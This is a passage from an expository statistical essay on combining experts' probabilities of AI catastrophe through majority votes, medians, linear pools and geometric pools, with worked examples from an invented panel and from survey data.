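| 101 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 90% |

As the group grows, its overall accuracy rises slightly and then levels off at 90%. The improvement comes entirely from the worlds without a catastrophe. In worlds with a catastrophe, a larger group does worse, because the majority outvotes the few people who saw the danger.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a theorem for voters who are competent in most circumstances but not all. The group's reliability still grows with its size, but its limit is the probability that the facts, such as the shared evidence, point the right way, plus half the probability that they point neither way. In the case where everybody votes no, the evidence points the right way 90% of the time. An earlier model by Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List similarly assumes that even an ideal reading of all the evidence can be wrong.

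Choosing different facts to hold fixed may not restore the original result. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are hard to justify together. Votes look independent only after one has fixed everything that influences several voters at once, including their shared evidence. But in some of those fixed situations the evidence is misleading, and most voters will be wrong. If one fixes less, competence becomes plausible again but independence becomes implausible.

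The event vote should work for some hypothetical groups. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 10% before anyone sees a clue, and each of 101 members then gets a private clue that points the right way 60% of the time, whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Suppose also that the clues are independent given the outcome. Someone who learns only that most of the clues point to a catastrophe should raise the probability from 10% to about 84%. Doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient may be in this situation, but AI researchers probably are not, because they mostly read the same papers and use the same models.

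Even in this well-informed group, all 101 members would vote no. An alarming clue raises a member's credence only from 10% to about 14%, and a reassuring clue lowers it to about 7%, so every member still thinks the catastrophe unlikely. The vote doesn't show how many members had alarming clues. If the organiser had asked whether the probability is more than 10%, members with alarming clues would have voted yes and the others no, and the motion would have passed whenever most clues pointed to a catastrophe. A threshold vote can therefore pick up information that an event vote misses, although "more than 10%" would greatly understate evidence that supports 84%.

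### A threshold vote is a vote on the median

In an odd-numbered group, a majority votes yes to "at least t" exactly when the median credence is at least t. With the members ranked by credence, if the median is at least t, the middle member and everyone ranked above her vote yes, and they are a majority. If the median is below t, the middle member and everyone ranked below her vote no, and they are a majority. For the same reason, a majority votes yes to "more than t" exactly when the median is more than t.

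An even-numbered group has two middle credences, a lower and an upper median. If four people have credences of 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%, the lower median is 5% and the upper median is 10%. The motion "at least 8%" then ties 2 to 2. If a tie is enough to pass a motion, "at least t" passes exactly when the upper median is at least t. If a motion needs more than half the votes, it passes exactly when the lower median is at least t. Reports usually give the midpoint of the two medians, here 7.5%. This can mislead readers into thinking that a majority would back "at least 6%", which would also tie.

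The idea that the median is the estimate a majority cannot reject goes back to the statistician Francis Galton. According to Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Galton had in mind a jury setting damages and a committee deciding how much money to grant. More than half the members think any sum below the median is too low, and more than half think any sum above it is too high. In the chapter *Statistical Investigations*, Pearson quotes Galton's complaint that the average gives power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness.

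Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, tested the idea using a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess the weight of a fat ox after it had been slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible cards, leaving 787 guesses. He reported a median of 1,207 lb, which was 9 lb (0.8%) above the true weight of 1,198 lb. The middle half of the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 lb. Galton thought the result was more creditable to democratic judgment than one might have expected.

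More than a century later, the economist Kenneth Wallis checked Galton's papers at University College London and found that both figures were slightly wrong (*Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, 2014). The ox weighed 1,197 lb and the median guess was 1,208 lb, an error of 11 lb. The mean guess was exactly right. Galton had used this contest to argue for the median, but the mean did better, though a single contest is weak evidence about which is better in general.

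A reader in Cornwall objected that most of the competitors were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle. Galton (1907) replied that there were too many competitors for most to be experts, but admitted that he had no facts to test this. For AI risk, the number of experts matters less than how the butchers became good judges. They guessed often, saw the dressed weight and corrected themselves, and AI researchers have had no such practice in predicting human extinction.

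A vote at one threshold shows only whether the median lies above or below it, but votes at two thresholds can give an estimate of the median. In 1899 Galton explained how to calculate it, assuming that the members' estimates follow a normal distribution. In his example, 40% of an assembly prefers a sum below 100 and 80% a sum below 500. Let m be the median and q the distance from it to either quartile. In a normal distribution, 40% of values lie below m − 0.38q and 80% lie below m + 1.25q. Setting these equal to 100 and 500 gives a median of 193. Members only have to say whether the sum should be higher or lower than each one proposed, so the method may also suit people who dislike putting a number on the risk of human extinction.

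In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 49% of the answers were below 10% and 74% were below 25%. From these two shares, Galton's method gives a median of about 10.6%, close to the reported 10%. But it puts the lower quartile at about −4.5%, which is not a possible probability, whereas the real one was 1%. The method assumes a bell curve, which fits these answers badly because they have a long upper tail. Galton suggested checking the first estimate by taking two more votes close to it, and that check seems essential for catastrophe risk.

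### What a correct threshold vote requires

A threshold vote needs its own standard for which answer is correct. Suppose the evidence supports a particular probability of AI catastrophe. A member is then right if her credence is on the same side of t as that probability. For example, if the evidence supports 15% and the motion is "at least 10%", members with credences of 11% and 90% are both right, and a member at 9% is wrong. The theorem requires each member to be more likely than not to be on the right side, independently of the others.

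A member can satisfy this condition at one threshold and not at another. The ox competition illustrates this because the ox's weight was known. A vote on whether the ox weighed more than 1,150 lb would have correctly passed with nearly 80%. By Wallis's corrected figures, a vote on whether it weighed more than 1,197 lb would have wrongly passed by 434 to 353. A majority is wrong when the threshold falls between the truth and the group's median, so the further the median is from the truth, the more thresholds the majority will get wrong.

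In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of the answers were at least 10%. If a randomly chosen respondent is treated as a voter on the motion "at least 10%", her competence is 0.51 if the evidence supports 10% or more and 0.49 if it supports less, and the votes look the same in either case. With a competence of 0.51, a majority of 101 independent voters would be right only 58% of the time, and a majority of 1,489, the number of answers in the survey, about 78% of the time. With a competence of 0.49, the majority of 1,489 would be wrong about 78% of the time.

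A clearer majority doesn't remove this problem. Only 26% of the answers were 25% or higher, so "at least 25%" would have failed by about three to one. If the evidence supports less than 25%, each voter's competence was 74%, and a majority of 101 independent voters would almost certainly be right. If the evidence supports 25% or more, competence was 26%, and the majority would almost certainly be wrong. The theorem's conclusion about the group depends on an assumption about individual competence, and a lopsided vote is not evidence for that assumption.

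Researchers could lean the same way for many reasons. They might underestimate dangers from their own work, or those who worry most might be the most likely to answer a survey on AI. In either case, adding more voters would not correct the majority's error.

### The 10% line in the panel and the survey

The invented panel has credences of 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55%, with a median of 10%. In the table, everyone votes as her credence implies.

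| Motion | Voting yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe will happen | E | Fails, 1 to 4 |
| The probability is at least 1% | B, C, D, E | Passes, 4 to 1 |
| The probability is at least 10% | C, D, E | Passes, 3 to 2 |
| The probability is more than 10% | D, E | Fails, 2 to 3 |
| The probability is at least 25% | D, E | Fails, 2 to 3 |

The event vote has the same result as a vote on whether the probability is more than 50%. The results at 10% depend on member C, whose credence is exactly 10%. She votes yes to "at least 10%" and no to "more than 10%", so most of the panel puts the risk at 10% or more, and most of the panel also puts it at 10% or less.

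The real survey has the same feature as C's position. In it, 51% of the 1,489 answers were at least 10%, so 22 answers of exactly 10% would be enough to leave "more than 10%" without a majority.

The median makes it unnecessary to count those answers. SMARTmania gives a median of 10% for the 1,489 people who answered. If the median is exactly 10%, at most 744 answers can be higher, so "more than 10%" cannot have a majority. It could have one if the true median were slightly above 10% and was rounded down, but that is unlikely because most people answer in round numbers. Portfolio attaches the 10% median to the general question alone, in which case the same argument applies to the answers to that question. So the statement that most AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment depends on the words "at least".

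Sampling error is another reason not to rely on that majority. Even if the respondents were a random sample of researchers, a result of 51% from 1,489 people would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it could easily have come from a population in which 49% would vote yes.

Reports of the 2023 survey blurred the difference between "more than 10%" and "at least 10%". On one version of the question, 51.4% of respondents put the risk above 10%. DailyAI, a technology news site, reported this as the share who saw "at least a 10% chance", although the AI Impacts post it reproduced had "over 10%". If even a few people answered exactly 10% on that version, the share who saw at least a 10% chance was higher than 51.4%.

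A comparison in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* has a similar flaw, because the 38% for "extremely bad" outcomes includes answers of exactly 10% and the shares reported beside it do not. Applying the same rule to both would have widened the gap. The figures of 51.4% for 2023 and 51% for 2024 also don't establish a trend, because the first counts answers above 10% to one version of the question, while the second counts answers of 10% or higher to three versions combined.

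An organiser can avoid most of this by not setting the threshold at a popular answer. Hardly anyone says 9% or 11%, so motions of "at least 9%" and "at least 11%" would leave few people on the boundary, and the difference between the two results would show how many had answered 10%. A survey that already has the credences can publish the shares below 10%, at exactly 10% and above 10%.

### What a vote loses and what it protects against

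A threshold vote does not record how far each member's estimate is from the threshold. A government that heard only the vote count could not tell a group whose members nearly agree on a modest risk from one in which most members expect disaster.

Two actual groups show the same thing. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a median answer of 10.0% from its 241 AI models, with the middle 90% of them between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers in the 2024 survey also had a median of 10%, but their quartiles were 1% and 25%. A motion of "at least 5%" would pass in both groups and one of "at least 20%" would fail in both, so the votes would not show that extreme answers are common among the researchers and rare among the models.

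Yes-or-no answers can also hide differences between methods of combining probabilities. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, take two sources that give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 for the same claim. Averaging gives 0.55, and multiplying the odds gives 0.63. Both count as a yes if the threshold is one half, so someone who checks only whether the yes was correct cannot learn which number was better.

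A vote at a single threshold can also miss a large change of opinion. Suppose that after an alarming year the members of the invented panel move to 5%, 9%, 10%, 50% and 90%. Four of the five are now much more worried, none is less worried, and the mean has risen from 18.2% to 32.8%. The motion "at least 10%" still passes by 3 to 2, because nobody has crossed 10%.

The same insensitivity protects the result from extreme answers. If E raised her credence from 55% to 100%, the mean would rise to 27.2%, but no vote on a threshold up to 55% would change. If A said 0% instead of 0.1%, no motion in the table would change either. In his reply to the letters about the ox, Galton noted that removing one value from a list moves the median by only half a place but can move the mean of a short list a great deal.

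A majority vote also makes exaggeration less useful to a member who wants to steer the group. When the group averages its members' probabilities, D can raise the result by saying 95% when she believes 25%. In a vote on whether the risk is "at least 10%", she votes yes either way, so exaggerating gains her nothing. This matters when the members know that newspapers or ministers will use the result.

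Whether it is good to ignore extreme credences depends on why they are extreme. If E misread the question or wants attention, it is right that she gets only one vote. But if she has seen something at her laboratory that the others haven't, her 55% still counts the same as a 10% would. Discussion before the vote can help, because her reasons may change the others' credences and so their votes.

A group can recover some of the lost detail by voting at several thresholds. On the invented panel, votes at 1%, 10%, 25% and 50% would show that one member is below 1%, one is at 50% or more, and one is in each of the three ranges between. With enough thresholds, the votes contain almost the same information as the credences.

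## Averaging the probabilities

An organiser who already has the members' credences can skip the votes and average the numbers. Statisticians call the result a linear pool. If p₁, …, pₙ are the credences of n members, the pooled probability is

p̄ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where no weight w is negative and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, each one is 1/n and the linear pool is the ordinary mean. For the invented panel it is (0.1% + 1% + 10% + 25% + 55%)/5 = 18.2%.

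Unequal weights give some members more influence on the pooled probability. If E has twice the weight of each colleague, she gets 1/3, the others get 1/6 each, and the pooled probability rises to 24.4%. If one member has a weight of 1, the group adopts her credence. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) call this a dictatorship. Depending on the weights, the panel's pooled probability can be anywhere from A's 0.1% to E's 55%.

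### Two requirements that only a linear pool meets

János Aczél and Carl Wagner (1980) and Kevin McConway (1981) derived the linear pool from two requirements. Dietrich and List state them as follows, where Pᵢ(A) is member i's probability for a claim A and P(A) is the group's.

- Eventwise independence: the group's probability of a claim depends only on the members' probabilities of that claim. For each claim A there is a function D such that P(A) = D(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)).
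- Unanimity preservation: if the members agree on the probability of everything, the group agrees with them. If P₁ = P₂ = … = Pₙ, then P is the same as each of them.

If there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only methods that meet both requirements for every possible set of opinions. With only two outcomes, such as catastrophe and no catastrophe, other methods also meet them, including the median when the group has an odd number of members. The median no longer meets both requirements when there is a third outcome, as an example with three invented forecasters shows.

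| | Extinction | Disempowerment without extinction | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 2% | 20% | 22% | 78% |
| Forecaster 2 | 20% | 2% | 22% | 78% |
| Forecaster 3 | 2% | 2% | 4% | 96% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 22% | 78% |
| Mean | 8% | 8% | 16% | 84% |

The medians are 2% for extinction, 2% for disempowerment and 22% for "either". These are inconsistent because the probabilities of two outcomes that exclude each other must add up to the probability of "either". The means do add up. For a method to guarantee this, the function D must satisfy D(x₁ + y₁, …, xₙ + yₙ) = D(x₁, …, xₙ) + D(y₁, …, yₙ), where the x's are the members' probabilities of one outcome and the y's their probabilities of the other. Only a weighted sum satisfies this equation and stays between 0 and 1, and unanimity makes the weights add up to 1.

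Dietrich and List give two practical reasons for eventwise independence. A panel can deal with one claim at a time, and nobody can change the pooled probability of one claim by adding others to the agenda. The second reason holds only if the panelists' own answers stay the same. Adding outcomes to a questionnaire can change those answers, as the AI Impacts survey suggests, and no pooling method can undo that.

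The requirement also has odd consequences for compound claims. In Dietrich and List's example, the group's probability of "snow or wind" must depend only on the members' probabilities of that combination, even if the members have told the organiser what they think about snow and about wind. A more serious objection is that linear pooling uses the members' probabilities without regard to the information behind them. Dietrich and List conclude that it can be defended as a fair representation of the members' opinions, but not as a way of finding the truth.

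Elkin and Pettigrew defend averaging on grounds of accuracy. If a group's probabilities are not a weighted average of its members', there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. For a single claim, this argument rules out very little. It rules out a pooled figure of 60%, because everyone on the panel would expect 55% to be more accurate, but it allows any figure from 0.1% to 55%.

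### When the average is exactly right

Averaging gives the correct probability in one situation, which Tammet and colleagues describe as a case where one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Suppose the shares of red balls in five urns are 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55%. If someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball, the probability that it is red is 18.2%, the mean of the five shares.

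Applied to the panel, this means that one member has the right picture of how AI will develop, that her credence is the correct probability on that picture, and that each member's weight is the chance that the right picture is hers. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(A is right) × 0.1% + P(B is right) × 1% + … + P(E is right) × 55%.

This reading also explains how the average relates to a threshold vote. If each member is equally likely to be right, there is a 60% chance that the correct probability is at least 10%, because three of the five members (C, D and E) gave estimates that high. So a person can consistently believe that the motion "at least 10%" is probably correct and that the catastrophe has an 18.2% chance of happening.

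The formula's assumptions are hard to meet for AI risk. All five members could be wrong. Their credences may also already be averages. D could think catastrophe certain if one picture of AI is right and impossible otherwise, give that picture a 25% chance, and report 25%. The formula would then need the probability of catastrophe on each picture, which can't be recovered from D's 25%.

Averaging works badly when members each know something relevant that the others don't. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and reports probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. Another sees nothing under the second bed and reports 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the average gives that bed only 49.98% and the other two about 25% each. Likewise,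 if A's 0.1% rests on a sound argument that her colleagues haven't heard, the panel's average will hardly reflect it.

### Why the mean beats the average member

Averaging has a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone being right. Let y be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that member i's penalty under the Brier score is (pᵢ − y)². Her distance from the outcome is her distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the outcome:

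pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − p̄)² + (p̄ − y)² + 2(pᵢ − p̄)(p̄ − y).

When we average this over the members, the last term disappears, because the distances above and below the mean cancel out. Rearranging what is left gives

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The squared error of a group's mean answer is the members' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby proved this in 1994, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) presents their result as a theorem about combining the predictions of machine-learning models. The social scientist Scott Page popularized it as the "diversity prediction theorem". It also holds for weighted averages if all three terms use the same weights.

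The variance of the panel's credences is 0.042. If no catastrophe occurs, the members' average penalty is 0.075 and the mean credence's penalty is 0.075 − 0.042 = 0.033. If one occurs, the members' average penalty is 0.711 and the mean's is 0.711 − 0.042 = 0.669. In both cases, adopting the mean gives a penalty 0.042 lower than the expected penalty from adopting a randomly chosen member's credence.

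Even so, the mean can do worse than most members. Without a catastrophe, A, B and C all have smaller penalties than the mean, whose penalty is below the members' average only because E's penalty of 0.303 raises that average. The mean can also be far from the truth. The identity works for any target, so y can also stand for the probability that the evidence supports. If that is 1%, B is exactly right and the mean is 17 percentage points too high, yet the mean's penalty is still smaller than the members' average (0.030 against 0.071).

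Elkin and Pettigrew report that the equally weighted mean is the only pool with this guarantee when the target can take any value, as a price can. For an event, other pools can have it too, because the outcome can only be 0 or 1. On the invented panel, any figure between about 16% and 27% would have a lower penalty than the members' average whether or not the catastrophe happened. The median of 10% would not, since its penalty would be 0.81 if the catastrophe happened, above the members' average of 0.711.

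The guarantee also depends on using squared error as the penalty. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match each proper scoring rule with its own way of averaging. They match squared error with the linear pool and a logarithmic penalty with the average of log-odds.

A more diverse group is not necessarily more accurate, even though the variance has a minus sign in front of it, because a change that increases the variance usually changes the average error as well. If E's credence were 95% instead of 55%, the variance would triple, from 0.042 to 0.126, but without a catastrophe the mean's penalty would double, from 0.033 to 0.069. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises Page for inferring from the minus sign that a more diverse group must be more accurate, and gives an example in which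 diversity more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold.

### One high answer

E alone contributes 11 of the panel's 18.2 percentage points. Without her, the mean would be 9.0%. An equally weighted mean of n credences is always at least the highest credence divided by n. If 99 people put a risk at 0.01% and one person puts it at 50%, the mean is 0.51%, about fifty times the other 99 people's estimate. So for very small risks, the mean mostly reflects how many people gave high answers.

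One remedy is the trimmed pool, which *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes as dropping some of the forecasts before averaging the rest. Dropping A and E from the panel leaves a mean of 12%. Removing E alone would lower the mean by 9.2 points, while removing A alone would raise it by only 4.5, so dropping both is less even-handed than it looks.

Trimming can also hide a real danger. If there is a one-in-five chance that E's view of AI is right, the risk is at least 11% whatever the others think, and dropping her answer leaves out that 11%.

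### Lost agreement about independence

Even if every member considers two claims independent, the claims may not be independent under the group's average probabilities. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, give an example with two people. One gives two events probabilities of 50% each, the other 80% and 60%, and both consider the events independent. Their probabilities that both events happen are therefore 25% and 48%, which average 36.5%. If the events were independent under the average probabilities, this figure would be 35.75%, the product of the events' averages of 65% and 55%.

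That gap is tiny, but it was larger for the three judges who considered the capability premise and the control premise. Their mean credences were 63% in each premise and 33% in both. If the group adopted these means as its own opinion, learning that powerful systems existed would lower its probability that people could not control them from 63% to 0.33/0.63, or 52%, even though every judge thinks the two premises are independent.

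This link between the premises makes sense if exactly one judge is right. The arrival of powerful systems would then count against Judge 3, who had thought it unlikely and was one of the two judges who expected control to fail. Without that assumption, the link is an artefact of averaging. Dietrich and List point out that the usual alternatives to the linear pool can also lose independence, and that independence is worth preserving mainly where it reflects how the world works rather than a coincidence in people's numbers.

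### Why averages tend to be underconfident

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and likewise for every other probability. An average of calibrated forecasts usually isn't calibrated. Suppose a factory has an accident whenever a valve and an alarm both fail, and each fails half the time, independently. One inspector checks only the valve, and says 50% if it has failed and 0% if it works. Another does the same with the alarm. Both are calibrated. When both parts have failed, the average of their forecasts is 50%, but an accident is certain. When only one has failed, the average is 25%, but an accident is impossible.

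Statisticians call such forecasts underconfident because they are less decisive than the available information allows. A calibrated forecaster who says p has an average penalty of p(1 − p) over many such forecasts. For the mean forecast p̄, p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of the members' p(1 − p) plus the variance of their forecasts. By the crowd identity, the mean's actual penalty is the members' average penalty minus that variance. If the members are calibrated, the mean's average penalty is therefore lower than the average of p̄(1 − p̄) by twice the average variance. In the factory, the average of p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.156 and the mean's actual average penalty is 0.094. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a version of this result for a whole family of penalties.

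We can't tell from this whether 18.2% is too high or too low. In the factory, an average of 25% was too high and an average of 50% was too low. The result also assumes that the group's members are calibrated. Real experts may be overconfident, in which case averaging could bring them closer to the right level of confidence. Statisticians can correct an average by passing it through a curve fitted to past results. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) cites successful uses of this method for stock-market returns and daily temperatures, where new results arrive at least every trading day. There are no past AI catastrophes to fit such a curve to.

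Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a related problem for people who defer to experts. Suppose a minister with no opinion of her own would adopt either of two experts' probabilities if she heard only that one, and their average if she heard both. If she hears the first expert say 10%, she must expect the average to be 10%, and so must expect the second expert to say 10% too. The same holds if she hears the second expert first. If X and Y are the experts' probabilities, it follows that the expected value of XY equals that of X² and also that of Y². The expected value of (X − Y)² is then zero, so the minister must be sure that the experts will never disagree. Many other pooling methods have the same problem, so it isn't in itself a reason to prefer one of them.

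### Choosing the weights

Equal weights require no information about the members. According to Neyman, simple averages also often beat more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit quirks of past data. But weighting people equally can give some opinions more weight than others. If the organiser invites a sixth member who agrees with E, the mean becomes 24.4%, exactly as if E's weight had doubled. In a survey, who is invited and who replies affect the weight of each opinion in the same way.

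Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts by their measured accuracy. The experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their own field, to which the organiser knows or will learn the answers. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) gives the number of calibration questions as about ten. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives several values, such as one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below. She earns a high weight if the true answers fall below her values about as often as she said they would, and if her ranges are narrow enough to be informative.

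Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared these weights with equal ones in 33 professional studies. The performance weights did better in all but one study when the same questions were used to set and test them. Reusing the questions favours the performance weights, which did less well on questions held back for testing.

An organiser could write calibration questions about AI, for example on next year's benchmark scores or the computing power behind the largest models. But experts who forecast these well may not be better judges of human extinction. *Expert Elicitation* makes the general point that organisers turn to expert judgment when other data don't exist, and the same lack of data makes the judgments hard to check. Cooke's method is also hard to apply because it deals with quantities, while the panel's credences concern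 a single yes-or-no event. Ten yes-or-no questions would hardly separate a forecaster who rightly says 1% from one who rightly says 0.1%, since in both cases probably none of the events would happen.

If an organiser weights experts by expertise, the right weights may depend on the question. A virologist may know more about engineered pandemics, and a computer scientist more about loss of control. Suppose that these two routes to catastrophe can't both happen. The virologist gives them probabilities of 10% and 2%, and the computer scientist gives them 2% and 18%. If each expert has a weight of 0.9 in her own field and 0.1 in the other's, the pooled probabilities are 9.2% and 16.4%, which add up to 25.6%. But the experts' own totals are 12% and 20%, so no weighted average of those totals can exceed 20%. Dietrich and List note that weights that vary from claim to claim can produce this kind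 of contradiction. The organiser has to either use the same weights for every claim or calculate the overall probability by adding the pooled probabilities for each route.

In *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, Romeijn (2020) offers a way to set a weight without a track record. He considers someone who averages her own credence with a peer's. Under certain assumptions, the peer's weight equals the probability that he would vote yes if the claim were true, minus the probability that he would vote yes if it were false. A peer like the voters in the earlier example, who voted yes 15% of the time when a catastrophe was coming and 5% when it wasn't, would get a weight of 0.1. If C gave E this weight, C's credence would move from 10% to 14.5%. The method replaces a vague question about trust with a more definite one, but the answer is still C's opinion of E, and the interpretation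 covers only two people and one claim.

Neyman and Roughgarden show that an organiser can also learn the weights by trial and error. An organiser who pools forecasts repeatedly, and sees the outcome each time, can adjust the weights until the pool does nearly as well as it would have with the best fixed weights. This won't work for human extinction, because the organiser can't observe the outcome repeatedly. An organiser who can't defend one set of weights can at least report how much the result depends on them. Doubling one panel member's weight gives a pooled probability between 15.2% (if the member is A) and 24.4% (if it is E).

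## Averaging the log-odds, and choosing between the two averages

How sure a member is that the catastrophe won't happen hardly affects the linear pool. If A's credence were a thousand times lower, the panel's mean would still round to 18.2%. Averaging the members' log-odds gives very low answers much more influence, perhaps too much. Converting that average back to a probability gives the geometric pool, named for the geometric mean of the odds, which is 5.1% for the panel. The two averages rest on different ideas of why the members disagree, and most of the dispute about which to use is about those ideas.

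### From five credences to 5.1%

With equal weights, the geometric pool is the probability whose log-odds are the mean of the members' log-odds. For the panel, that mean is

(−6.91 − 4.60 − 2.20 − 1.10 + 0.20)/5 = −14.6/5 = −2.92.

The average log-odds of −2.92 correspond to odds of e^(−2.92) = 0.054. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.054/1.054 = 5.1%. Multiplying the five odds gives about 1 to 2.2 million, and the fifth root is about 1 to 18.5, which is the same answer.

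The result is lower than both the median of 10% and the mean. On the probability scale, E is 45 percentage points above C and A is only 10 points below her, so E pulls the mean up. On the log-odds scale, A is 4.7 below C and E is only 2.4 above, so A pulls the mean down. If an organiser gives one member twice the weight of each colleague, the result ranges from 2.7% (if the member is A) to 8.3% (if it is E). The linear pool ranged from 15.2% to 24.4% in the same test, so the geometric pool is more sensitive to the weights in relative terms.

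### Evidence that arrives before or after pooling

The main advantage of the geometric pool appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose two members have credences of 10% and 50%, and both learn something four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each member's odds quadruple. The group can either pool the members' updated credences or update the pooled probability directly.

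| | Member at 10% | Member at 50% | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 10% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Members update, then the group pools | 31% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| Group pools, then updates | | | 63% | 57% |

The geometric pool gives 57% either way, because the evidence adds the same amount (ln 4, or 1.39) to every member's log-odds and therefore to their mean. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. If all the respondents agree on how strong the new evidence is, someone reading a survey months later can update the published figure and get the result that a new survey would give. But people who disagree about AI risk may also disagree about what an alarming incident shows.

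When the members update before pooling, the linear pool gives 55% because the weights stay equal after the evidence has favoured one of them. If exactly one member has the right picture, new evidence should change the weights as well as the credences. The member at 50% had considered this evidence about twice as likely as his colleague had, so his weight should rise to about 66% once it turns up. With the new weights, the average of 31% and 80% is 63%, the same as pooling first.

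External Bayesianity concerns evidence that everyone sees, whereas Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider evidence that people gather separately. Suppose two people start with the same opinions about a coin of unknown bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, the other sees 30 heads in a different 100, and each reports a probability for every possible bias. The geometric pool of their reports is what either of them would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The pool reflects the right proportion of heads but understates the strength of the evidence, since together they saw 100 heads in 200 tosses.

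They also prove that, for equal samples and a wide range of starting opinions, this pool gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to the ordinary mean of the two people's probabilities. The choice of average therefore depends on what the members report. Suppose one person has seen 10 heads in 100 tosses and the other 50 in 100, and both started out thinking every bias was equally likely. Their probabilities for the next toss are 10.8% and 50%. The mean is 30.4%, very close to the 30.2% that all 200 tosses support, while averaging their log-odds gives 25.8%. For experts who estimate a frequency from separate samples, the ordinary mean of their final probabilities is the better choice.

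### One member near zero

The geometric pool's main weakness is its response to a single very low answer. In the table, only A's credence changes.

| A's credence | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.01% | 18.2% | 3.3% |
| 1 in a million | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 15 million | 18.2% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 18.2% | 0% |

The row for 1 in 15 million is plausible, because that was the median answer to the Forecasting Research Institute's "1 in X" question about human extinction. A change in the answer format could therefore cut the geometric pool by a factor of six by changing only one member's answer.

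An answer of 0% forces the pool to 0%, even if the other four members say 99%. If one member says 0% and another says 100%, the pool is undefined. The answers to the 2023 AI Impacts question include both, so their geometric pool can't be calculated without editing them. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, had this problem with a survey about AI and changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. As a result, someone who said 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who said 100%. The choice of replacement greatly affects the pool. If A said 0%, replacing her answer with 1% would give a pool of 7.9%, and replacing it with one in a million would give 1.3%.

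Sometimes a near-zero answer deserves this influence. In the earlier example, a factory has an accident only if a valve and an alarm both fail. An inspector who finds a working valve rightly says 0%. If her colleague finds a broken alarm and says 50%, the geometric pool is correctly 0%, while the linear pool is 25%. In the example of the monster and the three beds, the linear pool gave the third bed only 50%, and the geometric pool gives it 95%. In both cases the low answers come from people who checked. No member of an AI panel can have checked anything so decisive, so A's 0.1% must rest on an argument or a general outlook.

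The geometric pool also depends on how finely the question divides the outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction 2% and disempowerment without extinction 20%, and another gives 20% and 2%. Both put the probability of one or the other at 22%, so the pool is 22% if the organiser asks only about that. If the organiser instead asks about all three outcomes separately, takes the geometric mean for each, and rescales the results to add up to 100%, the pooled probability of extinction or disempowerment is 14%. The linear pool gives 22% both times. An organiser who uses the geometric pool should therefore fix the list of outcomes before seeing the answers.

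### Extremizing and multiplying

Extremizing means multiplying the averaged log-odds by a factor above 1. With a factor of 1.5, the panel's −2.92 becomes −4.38 and the pooled probability falls from 5.1% to 1.2%. The usual justification is that each member has only part of the available evidence. Members with little evidence stay close to their starting point, and so does their average, although their combined evidence would justify more confidence.

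Multiplicative pooling adds up the members' log-odds instead of averaging them, which is the same as extremizing the average by a factor equal to the number of members. For the panel, the sum is −14.6, a probability of about 1 in 2 million. This is the correct answer if all five members started at 50%, each then saw evidence independent of the others' given the outcome, and each judged her own evidence perfectly.

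The starting probability is easy to overlook when combining estimates. Neyman gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have it as for people who don't. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease. Suppose two doctors each run such a test, get a positive result and report 1%. If the tests are independent, the correct probability is about 9%. Multiplying the doctors' odds gives 0.01%, which is below the starting 0.1%, because multiplying odds counts each 1% as evidence against the disease, even though both doctors had raised their estimates from 0.1%. Dividing the product by the starting odds once gives the correct 9%. With n members, the organiser has to divide by the starting odds n − 1 times.

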